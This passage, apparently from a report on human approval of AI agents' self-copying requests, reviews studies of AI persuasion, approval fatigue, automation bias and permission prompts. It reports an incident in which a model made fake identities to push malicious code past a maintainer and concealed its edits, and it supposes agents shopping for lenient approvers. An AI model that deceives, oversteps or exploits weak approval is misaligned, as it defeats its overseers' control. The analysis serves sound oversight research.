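These experiments measure persuasion, much of which may have been rational. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, tests manipulation specifically, in experiments on public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India. It separates efficacy, how much a model's manipulation changes what people believe and do, from propensity, how often the model uses manipulative techniques. An approver needs protection against both. A model that often manipulates clumsily may get few bad approvals, while one that rarely manipulates but does it well could get a single approval that matters more than all the others.

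### How rarely people notice

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice when an AI agent is misleading them, as an approver might hope to. Each of the 303 participants, most of whom used AI often, completed three realistic tasks with an agent, such as choosing a job candidate, answering email or booking travel. The researchers had secretly tampered with the agents. One travel-booking agent inflated the price of an option so that the user would choose a competitor, and a programming agent recommended a malicious software package.

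Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable. Even "unsure" counted as noticing.

| Warning shown to participants | Share who noticed anything |
|---|---|
| One general notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A small reminder with every reply | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the task when the agent's output was suspicious | 25.0% |

Only 2.7% correctly identified the attack, though about three quarters had said beforehand that they felt confident about spotting problems with AI. One participant said they had been focused on solving the problem, and Li and colleagues think such absorption in the task is the main reason people missed the attack. This explanation fits the region B employee, who wants the migration finished.

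Technical experts noticed slightly less often than other users with every type of warning. With the one-off notice, for example, the rates were 6.8% for experts and 9.6% for other users. Li and colleagues suggest that experts judge the quality of the work and take the process for granted. The gap is only a few people, so it is weak evidence that expertise hurts, but there is no sign that expertise helps.

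The rates also need some caution, because Li and colleagues describe three groups of about 100 people in one part of the paper and groups of 183, 60 and 60 in another. The interrupting alert is a generous test too, because a real system would first have to recognise that the agent's output was suspicious. Even with the alert, three quarters of the participants missed the problem. But these participants were completing tasks, and someone whose only job is to approve or refuse a copy would probably be more attentive.

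Approvers who know that an AI might be lying may still fail to detect it. In *RogueAI* (2026), a game in which one of two AI agents is lying, players knew this from the start and could question the agents up to eight times. They picked the liar in 235 of 415 sessions, or 56.6%, when guessing would have given 50%. Players who used all eight questions did no better than average. Players had little evidence except the conversation, whereas an approver can often check a claim against the company's records, and questioning the agent at length looks like a poor substitute for that check.

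### The maintainer who refused

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 pressed a real person to approve malicious code in July 2026. AISI was testing whether models could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and had given them internet access and switched off some safeguards. The model tried to add the code to a public software project unrelated to the test. It needed a maintainer's approval, so it created several fake identities to press for it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but the maintainer refused to approve the code.

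AISI concluded that the model deceived people in pursuit of its task, though nobody had told it to. The instructions in some runs had wrongly led the model to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, but AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, which also occurred in runs with correct instructions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs, though most of these were less serious. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment". AISI (2026) found no real-world harm.

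The maintainer's refusal is encouraging, but it may overstate how well an approver would do. The maintainer was dealing with strangers, whom people who look after public software have learned to distrust. Li and colleagues point out that people are much less suspicious of an agent they have deployed themselves. AISI also says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

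AISI then tried to find out how the model had understood its target. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the episode in a simulation and added as many as 16 pieces of evidence to the model's notes that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. When they stopped the model and asked, it more often answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds as the evidence grew. But when they let it continue the task, it attacked in every run they observed. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the other six models they tested also often attacked in cases where they said, when asked separately, that attacking would cause harm.

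Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human programmers have such files in their projects. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason, and every one supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this motivated reasoning but can't fully verify it, because the model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. All their evidence comes from cybersecurity tasks.

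If agents reason this way when they ask to copy themselves, their requests could be misleading even if they don't plan to mislead anyone. An agent that needs a copy to finish its job might convince itself that a second account is harmless and then describe it as harmless. An investigator who looked for a lie in its reasoning would find what looked like a sincere mistake. Asking about the copy in a separate conversation would also be an unsafe test of the agent's honesty, since a good answer there is weak evidence of what the same model will do in the middle of a task.

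### If AI persuades better than any human

None of these studies had an AI ask someone for permission to copy itself. Nobody knows how often a persuasive agent would get approval, or how much more often than an honest agent it would get approval for a dangerous copy. Opinions about public policy may be easier to shift than an approver's decision, because the approver has a duty to refuse bad requests. But an approver usually wants the job done, while the people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had no reason to want what the persuaders were offering.

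Human approval would be worthless if an AI could talk anyone into anything. The AI would get approval whether the copies were safe or dangerous, so the approval would be no evidence of their safety, and the approver's judgement would not affect the outcome. Some people would say that approval becomes worthless as soon as AI can persuade better than any human, but this assumes that nobody could resist such an AI.

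But an AI can persuade better than humans without being irresistible. Text-based AI has already outperformed elite debaters at persuasion by four to five points out of 100, and about half of the people who started out opposed to a policy still didn't support it afterwards. A good lawyer persuades better than almost any client, yet we accept that clients can agree to what their lawyers recommend. An approval based on accurate and complete facts, which the approver has weighed, isn't void just because the agent that presented them was eloquent.

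The most important test is whether approvers still refuse the requests they should refuse. A company could measure this by having agents argue for some copies it knows to be dangerous and others it knows to be safe, then comparing how often approvers say yes to each. If they approve far fewer of the dangerous copies, approval still screens out some danger, however persuasive the agents are. If the approval rates converge, the company can no longer treat a yes as evidence that a copy is acceptable, and it would be reckless to let the agents keep asking in the same way.

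An AI's persuasive power also depends on how it can communicate. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI was more persuasive than the coached debaters, but only matched them when it had to write short messages at human speed. An agent that can only fill in a few fixed fields has far less opportunity to persuade than one that can argue with the approver at length. An approval given through such a form could therefore be valid even if the same model would have obtained a worthless one in open conversation.

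## Deliberation, click-through and approval fatigue

An agent that can only fill in a short form has little chance to manipulate anyone, but it can still get a careless approval. Suppose the region B request had stated every material fact plainly, and the employee, on the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon, had clicked Approve as soon as the window opened. Nobody would have misled the employee, who would have understood the facts if they had read them. The approval would still be nominal, because the employee never made a decision.

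### What deliberation requires

Faden and Beauchamp accept that a patient can consent on a whim, but an approver who decides for other people owes it to them to think first. At a minimum, approvers have to attend to the request, be able to refuse it, and weigh the reasons for and against making the copy.

To give informed approval, an approver has to consider the specific request. One who says yes because the last forty requests were harmless has only thought about those forty. Earlier deliberation can still count. For example, an engineer might spend a morning deciding to allow extra instances that run in the company's own account and shut down by Friday, and later take three seconds to check that a request meets those conditions and approve it. The region B copy would not meet them, but the engineer would have to look at the request to notice.

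The approver must also know they can refuse and be able to do so in practice. The trustees in *Turner v Turner* didn't know they had a choice. An employee may know about the Deny button but have a manager who complains about every delay, or an agent that resends the same request a minute later. After enough of this, the employee may stop considering Deny.

Whether an approver weighed the reasons is the hardest part to observe. One test is whether the same approver would have refused a dangerous request. If they would have approved anything on the screen, the reasons shown there made no difference. A careful approver can fail this test by missing a well-hidden danger, and one who refuses at random may pass by luck. But a company can run it by planting dangerous requests, just as it can test approvers against a persuasive agent.

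Measuring how long approvers take is easier, because software can record it automatically. A very short time can rule out deliberation, since nobody reads 500 words in two seconds. A long time is much weaker evidence that the approver deliberated, because they may have stepped away or struggled with a confusing screen. In the interface experiment described earlier, people who used the consent ledger decided about five seconds faster than those who used the chronological log and, if anything, approved fewer harmful requests.

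### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening without consequence. Just as people who live beside a railway stop noticing the trains, people who see many prompts stop reading them.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* summarises some of the research on how people responded to approval prompts in ordinary software, long before AI agents existed. In 2010, Böhme and Köpsell found that people accept consent dialogs with little thought when they resemble familiar boilerplate. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that few people paid attention to, or understood, the permissions Android listed during app installation. Akhawe and Felt's 2013 field study of browser warnings was more encouraging, finding that a warning's effectiveness depended strongly on its design.

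The 2010 finding is probably the most relevant to self-copying. A company might get one copying request a year, too few to tire anyone. But if that request appears in the same window as the day's requests to edit files and run tests, with the same two buttons, the approver may treat it like the others.

Showing people fewer prompts doesn't necessarily make them more careful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. Another first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for actions such as spending money and deleting files, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11.

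The group with rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they were still prompted for most decisions. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, the user had approved 133. Yan compared whole designs that differed in several ways, so it isn't clear why the group with rules did worse. People may have felt that setting rules had already dealt with the danger.

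### The prevalence effect

People also miss dangers because the dangers are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in simulated airport baggage screening. When the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed quadrupled, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

People are especially likely to miss extremely rare items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

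Approvers can miss a bad request because they have seen so many requests (habituation) or because bad ones are rare (the prevalence effect). An approver who has handled ten copying requests a year for five years, all harmless, is unlikely to be tired of them but has learned to expect nothing wrong.

Signal detection theory, the standard way of analysing such errors, separates a person's *sensitivity* (how well they can tell targets from everything else) from their *criterion* (how much evidence they need before they report a target). Let H be the share of real targets that a person reports, and F the share of harmless items they wrongly report. The function z converts each share into a position on the bell curve. Then:

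> sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)
>
> criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

An approver reports a target by refusing a request. Someone who becomes more reluctant to refuse any request, good or bad, has a higher criterion but may have the same sensitivity as before.

When targets become rare, people mostly want more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which targets appeared in about half of the trials with searches in which they appeared in 30% or fewer. Rarity raised the criterion, which is how much evidence people require before reporting a target, by about 1.8 standard deviations. It had no clear effect on sensitivity, which is the ability to tell targets from non-targets. An approver who lets a dangerous copy through might therefore have caught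 it if dangerous requests had been common.

Experience doesn't seem to help much. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and security officers. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards become rare.

Part of the reason is that people stop looking sooner when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers then look at fewer objects and decide faster that nothing is there. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues forced people to respond more slowly, but this didn't help them find more of the rare targets. This is another reason to treat time as a poor measure of deliberation.

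The shift was also larger, Caruso and colleagues found, when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Without that feedback, it reversed in some tasks where people sorted items into categories, and they started counting harmless items as targets. Approvers of self-copying probably get misleading feedback. After each approval the work continues and nothing bad seems to happen, which may feel like proof that the request was safe, but everything would look the same for a while if a copy kept running unnoticed after its job ended.

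These experiments are only indirect evidence about approvals, because nearly all of them involved searching images and few used targets rarer than 1%. Smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts in the criterion, which can happen when journals favour striking results, so the true effect may be smaller than the average reported effect.

### How people answer Claude Code's prompts

The most direct evidence about permission prompts for AI agents comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) explains why the company would stop asking most users to approve each action. In auto mode, an automated check reviews the agent's actions and blocks the risky ones.

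Users had been approving 97% of permission prompts. An undated earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they were evidently willing to refuse some things. They may think more about a plan because it sets the direction of a job, while a permission prompt interrupts work already under way. The two rates aren't fully comparable, though, because users may reject a plan just because they want a different one, and plans may be wrong more often than commands are dangerous.

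Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had written rules that let some commands run automatically, and many of these rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

To find out whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what the testers knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous could run whatever the tester clicked. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published counts also show how far the two overlapped:

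| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed a yes from both, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the check stopped alone.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop may reflect approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people. Those who clicked fastest may also have got through the most prompts. Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because about 83% of testers who saw the dangerous command early approved it.

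The study has other limits. Anthropic published it in support of a change to its own product. The testers worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, which may have made them less careful than they would be with their own code. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The true rate for people doing real work could be higher or lower than 13.6%.

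Participants who saw the conventional prompt in the interface experiment did much better than Anthropic's testers, refusing 45% of harmful requests. The two groups consisted of different people judging different commands, and they also worked under different conditions. The experiment's participants only had to judge requests, half of which were harmful, whereas Anthropic's testers had a coding job to finish and saw one planted command among dozens of ordinary prompts. The prevalence effect would predict a gap in this direction.

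Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions where people approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the sessions, and users who chose auto mode may have been doing different work, so the comparison supports the company's case only weakly.

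The programmer Simon Willison (2026), commenting on the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour. But he points out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. The check missed 17% in Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and starting a lasting copy of an agent surely counts as one.

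### Judges who approve search warrants

Trained officials with a public duty might do better than paid testers, and search warrants provide a way to check. In the US, a police officer who wants a warrant writes a sworn statement, called an affidavit, and a judge decides whether it shows probable cause, roughly a reasonable basis for expecting to find evidence of a crime. This is much like a copying request, because whoever wants approval writes the description, and the people who would bear the consequences aren't there to object.

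*Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) covers 33,465 warrant applications that Utah police filed electronically between March 2017 and January 2020. The system recorded to the second when a judge opened and decided each application. Half of the reviews took about three minutes or less, and more than one in ten took a minute or less. Excluding applications that officers withdrew, judges approved 93% on first submission and 98% eventually.

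The length of an affidavit was only weakly correlated with how long the judge spent on it, at 0.069, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was just as weak when the researchers counted only the words that stated facts. Excluding drink-driving warrants, which judges said are nearly identical and need little reading, raised the median approval time by only 21 seconds. The researchers conclude that judges skimmed or didn't finish at least half of the applications they approved.

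In one case, a judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time raid in which police could enter without knocking. The affidavit contained nearly 2,700 words of dense factual justification. Reading it all in that time would require a speed of about 3,500 words a minute, while the average adult reads about 240, so the short review time here shows that the judge did not read the whole affidavit.

Judges took a median of 6 minutes 54 seconds to deny an application and 2 minutes 50 seconds to approve one. In principle, approvals should take longer, since a judge can deny an application after finding one missing element but has to check all of them before approving it. Denials probably take longer because judges open an application expecting to approve it and slow down only if something looks wrong.

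These figures don't show how many applications the judges should have refused, and nobody has an independent count. The researchers read 231 randomly chosen approved warrants and found several with thin or inadequate grounds. They also read 40 of the warrants that judges had approved within a minute. One of these, which the judge had spent 39 seconds on, allowed police to seize a rose gold iPhone without saying whose it was.

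Some judges approved nearly every application, but others approved less than 80%, so it would be unfair to call all of this rubber-stamping. Several police officers said they often held back an application until a more favourable judge came on duty. An AI agent that can choose which employee to ask for permission to copy itself could similarly learn to seek out the more lenient ones.

The Utah judiciary disputes the study. *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (KSL NewsRadio, 2026) reports its claims that the data contained inaccuracies and that judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant. Much of the gap between that figure and the study's three minutes probably comes from the type of average. Three minutes is the median, which a few very long reviews hardly affect, while 12 minutes appears to be a mean, which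 they can raise a lot. The study's mean was about nine minutes, excluding the most extreme cases. Judges could average 12 minutes and still decide half of all applications in three minutes or less. The type of average doesn't explain the alleged inaccuracies in the data.

Judges are also less accountable for warrants than they might seem, because the legal system rarely corrects mistakes in issuing them. An approver who never hears about their bad approvals has little reason to become more careful, whatever their training.

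### How much a yes tells us

A company that receives a yes wants to know how much safer the copy is than it seemed before anyone reviewed it. The answer depends on the *likelihood ratio*:

> likelihood ratio = P(approve given dangerous) ÷ P(approve given safe)

How much an approval reassures depends on the approval rate for dangerous requests divided by the rate for safe ones. If approvers say yes to both equally often, this ratio is 1 and their approval carries no information about the danger. The further the ratio falls below 1, the more reassuring a yes becomes. The odds that an approved request is dangerous are the odds before approval multiplied by the ratio.

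Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands. If the approval rate for safe commands is 97%, a dangerous command is 0.89 times as likely to be approved as a safe one (0.864 ÷ 0.97). Suppose a copying request starts with a 10% chance of being dangerous, which is odds of 0.111. Approval at these rates multiplies the odds by 0.89, giving 0.099, so the chance that the request is dangerous falls only to about 9%.

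| Source of the figures | Dangerous requests approved | Safe requests approved | Likelihood ratio | A 10% risk becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, combined with ordinary users | 86.4% | about 97% | 0.89 | about 9% |
| The same, after 50 or more prompts | about 95% | about 97% | 0.98 | almost 10% |
| Interface experiment, conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 0.60 | about 6% |
| Interface experiment, consent ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 0.28 | about 3% |

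The first two rows mix two populations. The figures for dangerous commands come from paid testers, but the 97% comes from ordinary users and covers all their prompts, including any dangerous ones. The calculation should use the testers' own approval rate for safe prompts. If that was 90%, the ratio would be 0.96 and the risk would stay at 9.6%. Even if they approved every safe prompt, the ratio would fall only to 0.864 and the risk to about 8.8%. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but the testers' approval would be very weak evidence that a command is safe in any case.

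The rows from the interface experiment don't have this problem, because the same people judged both kinds of request. But half of their requests were harmful, so the 3% figure is probably too optimistic for a workplace where dangerous requests are rare. Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of the difference. The ledger group's sensitivity was about 1.77. If the group kept that sensitivity but became more reluctant to refuse, turning down only 3% of safe requests, it would approve about 54% of the dangerous ones. The ratio would rise to 0.56, and approval would reduce the 10% risk to about 6%.

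A refusal is much more informative than an approval. On the same mixed figures, testers were about 4.5 times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a safe one (13.6% against 3%), so a refusal would raise the estimated chance that a command is dangerous from 10% to about 34%. A company should take a refusal seriously even from people who usually click through.

The likelihood ratio describes a group of approvers under certain conditions, so it can't show whether a particular approval was informed. The 97% of prompts that users approved must include some that a careful person read and rightly accepted.

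### The reply that most requests are safe

We should expect a high approval rate when nearly all requests are safe, so the 97% by itself isn't evidence of a problem. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and ten are dangerous. A perfect approver would approve 990 of them, or 99%, while someone who never reads the requests would approve all 1,000. Their approval rates differ by only one percentage point, even though the second person let through all ten dangerous requests.

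For the same reason, a high approval rate can't show that the process is working either. To learn whether it is, a company has to know how people respond to dangerous requests. The worrying result from Anthropic is therefore the 13.6%, and the one from Utah is the poor quality of some warrants that judges approved.

A stronger version of the reply is that clicking through can be sensible. Participants who saw the conventional prompt in the interface experiment took about 16 seconds per decision. At that rate, a programmer who gets 100 prompts a day would spend almost half an hour on them. If nearly all the prompts concern file edits that are easy to reverse, the programmer may reasonably prefer an occasional mistake to checking every edit.

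Whether this holds depends on how bad a mistake would be. Let p be the chance that a request is dangerous. Refusing is the better choice when

> p × (cost of a mistaken yes) > (1 − p) × (cost of a needless no)

If a request has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being dangerous, refusing it is better than approving it only if a mistaken approval would do more than 999 times as much harm as a needless refusal. Few file edits would meet that condition. The region B copy might, because a mistaken approval would be so much harder to undo than a needless refusal. Checking the request properly would take a few minutes and could prevent both mistakes, so clicking through is hard to justify even if copying requests are almost always safe.

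## Following the machine's recommendation

Suppose the company adds a safety monitor, a separate program that rates each request before the employee sees it. The region B prompt now looks like this:

> Scale worker to region B? Safety monitor: low risk. Approve / Deny

The employee is alert when the first request of the day arrives. They open the details, notice that the worker will run in a second account and find this odd. They approve the request anyway because they assume the monitor has already considered this. The EU's AI Act mentions this tendency by name as automation bias, which means relying on a machine's recommendation, or the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself.

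This employee looked at the request and deferred to the monitor's label, whereas an approver with approval fatigue doesn't look at the request. Both approvals look the same in the log, but a company could tell them apart by having the monitor mark a harmless request "high risk". Someone who defers to the monitor would refuse it, while someone who clicks through everything would still approve it. Fewer prompts might help a tired approver but would do little for one who trusts the label.

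### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Following wrong advice is an error of commission. The employee makes one by approving the region B copy because it is labeled "low risk". An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. If the monitor looks only for malicious code and data loss, it won't flag the automatic restart, and the employee may never think to look for one. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), a paper about AI systems that leave out hazards when given a narrow task, points out that a person who trusts such a system is poorly placed to notice what it left out.

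The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier used simulated flights to study both errors in the 1990s. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

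Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen.

On average, the students underestimated the aid, thinking it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%. An approver can likewise believe that a monitor makes mistakes and still follow it when it makes one. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors.

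Students who had the aid still performed better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. A company that adds a monitor could therefore see fewer mistakes in total while its approvers miss dangers they would have caught without the monitor.

Skitka's next experiment tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Having a partner made no difference to either kind of error, nor did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction or telling students that they *must* check the aid against the gauges. Explaining the two errors beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on omission errors. The partners also had arithmetic problems to solve, so a colleague whose only job was to check might have done better.

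Holding people accountable has had mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), tested airline pilots in a flight simulator and found that imposing accountability on them did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable checked more and made fewer errors, though they may have been more conscientious to begin with. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) later studied students and found that making them answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. Putting an approver's name in a log is a much weaker form of accountability, particularly if the approver thinks the monitor is responsible for safety.

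### Attention, trust and experience

Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, gives the most influential explanation of these errors. Researchers had mostly treated automation bias separately from complacency, which means monitoring a machine too little, usually while busy with other tasks. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that the two overlap and that attention is central to both.

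On their account, a busy person has to choose what to look at. After a machine has been right many times, the person trusts it and gives less attention to the information it is supposed to summarise. Usually nothing bad happens, so checking less seems justified and the person checks even less. When the machine eventually misses something, the person isn't looking, and so makes an error of omission. When it gives wrong advice, the person may not check the evidence, or may look at it without taking it in, and so makes an error of commission.

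This helps explain why practice doesn't solve the problem. An approver who works for months with a monitor that is nearly always right will learn that checking is a waste of time. Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as novices and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Skitka's results suggest that this conclusion is slightly too strong, since one kind of training reduced commission errors, but the students who received it still followed more than two wrong instructions out of six.

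A study of 27 radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues shows how much experience can help. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, the radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
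|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than the others, but they still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with one. The researchers simulated the AI and chose its error rate, so these figures don't show how often a real product would mislead radiologists.

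### Doctors who consult language models

A language model's advice can come with a fluent explanation, which might make the advice harder to resist. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a test of this in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could use or ignore suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six patients.

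Physicians who received sound suggestions averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If the errors did no harm in the other three, the gap in the affected cases was about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians in each group chose to consult the model.

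The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it couldn't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. Because all the physicians were trained, it also couldn't measure how much the training helped, though flawed advice clearly still affected them.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians' answers with and without an AI's help. The 46 physicians, who worked in dermatology, each answered 16 questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and kept or changed their own answer.

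After seeing the AI's answers, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. That is a net benefit if all mistakes are about equally harmful, but the 23 new errors would cancel it if each did roughly five times as much harm as one of the corrected errors would have done. Wrongly approving a copy that nobody can easily stop could well do that much harm.

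In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where none of the AI's sources seemed to support its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. Some may have judged the sources generously because they were inclined to agree with the AI. Still, a "low risk" label with a link to the company's security policy might be harder to resist than the label alone, even if the policy doesn't cover copies that restart themselves.

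*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found less deference. Specialists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, and in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%) they abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so the rate when it was wrong must have been higher. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger.

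How much people defer to an AI also depends on how hard its output is to check. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 participants corrected an AI's errors less often when doing so took more effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that people defer more as an AI's output becomes harder to verify. Checking the region B label would mean finding out who owns an unfamiliar account and what its credentials can open, while accepting the label takes one click.

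### Displays that make people overconfident

Showing approvers the monitor's reasoning along with its verdict doesn't necessarily help them, even in a better display, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found when they tested a new display for their web-browsing agent. Each of the 12 participants judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They judged four using the ordinary record of the agent's steps and the other four using the new display, which put a green tick beside each requirement the agent had met.

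With the new display, participants took an average of 230 seconds to identify a wrong answer, down from 271 with the ordinary record. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly, up from 35. However, the published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the new one did not help them catch more errors. Their average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale.

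With so few people, these results are uncertain, and the increase in confidence only just exceeds what chance could easily produce. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks made people too confident, which is plausible because the ticks were based on the agent's own account of its work. When the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the display showed a tick. A "low risk" label would have the same flaw if the monitor based it on the requesting AI's description of the copy.

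It may be safer to show people the evidence without the AI's conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind paper (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), gave people an AI assistant for checking facts. People relied on the assistant too much when it showed its conclusion, explanation and confidence, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that people, even physicians, deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it before forming their own view. The region B employee reads "low risk" before learning anything else about the copy.

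### When deference is reasonable

Nobody can check everything, so following a good monitor's recommendation is often sensible. Trustees regularly rely on a lawyer's advice without redoing the legal research, and we usually still consider the decision theirs. An approver can reasonably defer to a monitor when it is independent of the requesting AI and more accurate than the approver on the question.

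A monitor is not independent of the agent just because it is a separate program. A monitor that reads only the agent's description can be misled by it, as all 15 models were in Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill's test. If the monitor and the agent use the same underlying model, they may also miss the same problems. The approver has much better reason to trust a monitor that inspects the account, the credentials and the restart settings itself.

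The monitor's accuracy has to be measured on the kind of request the approver is deciding. In Anthropic's study, an automated check blocked 89% of dangerous commands and did far better than the human testers, but those were programming commands. A company that gets one copying request a year may have no idea how accurate its monitor is on such requests. The approver also needs to know what the label covers, because "low risk" might refer only to the risk of malicious code and not to whether anyone can stop the copy.

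The likelihood ratio shows what an approver adds. Suppose a copying request has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the monitor labels 11% of dangerous requests and 95% of safe ones "low risk". The label's likelihood ratio is 0.11 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.12, so a request with that label has about a 1.3% chance of being dangerous. An approver who approves every request labelled "low risk" leaves that chance at 1.3%.

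If the approver could also tell dangerous requests from safe ones as well as people using the consent ledger did, with a ratio of 0.28, their approval would reduce the chance to about 0.4%. That estimate is optimistic, because the dangers a monitor misses are probably hard for people to spot too, but it shows what the company loses when the approver defers automatically. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, similarly warns that people who rate AI output might always defer to an assistant that "spoon-fed" them the answer with a persuasive explanation, which could negate the benefit of involving a human.

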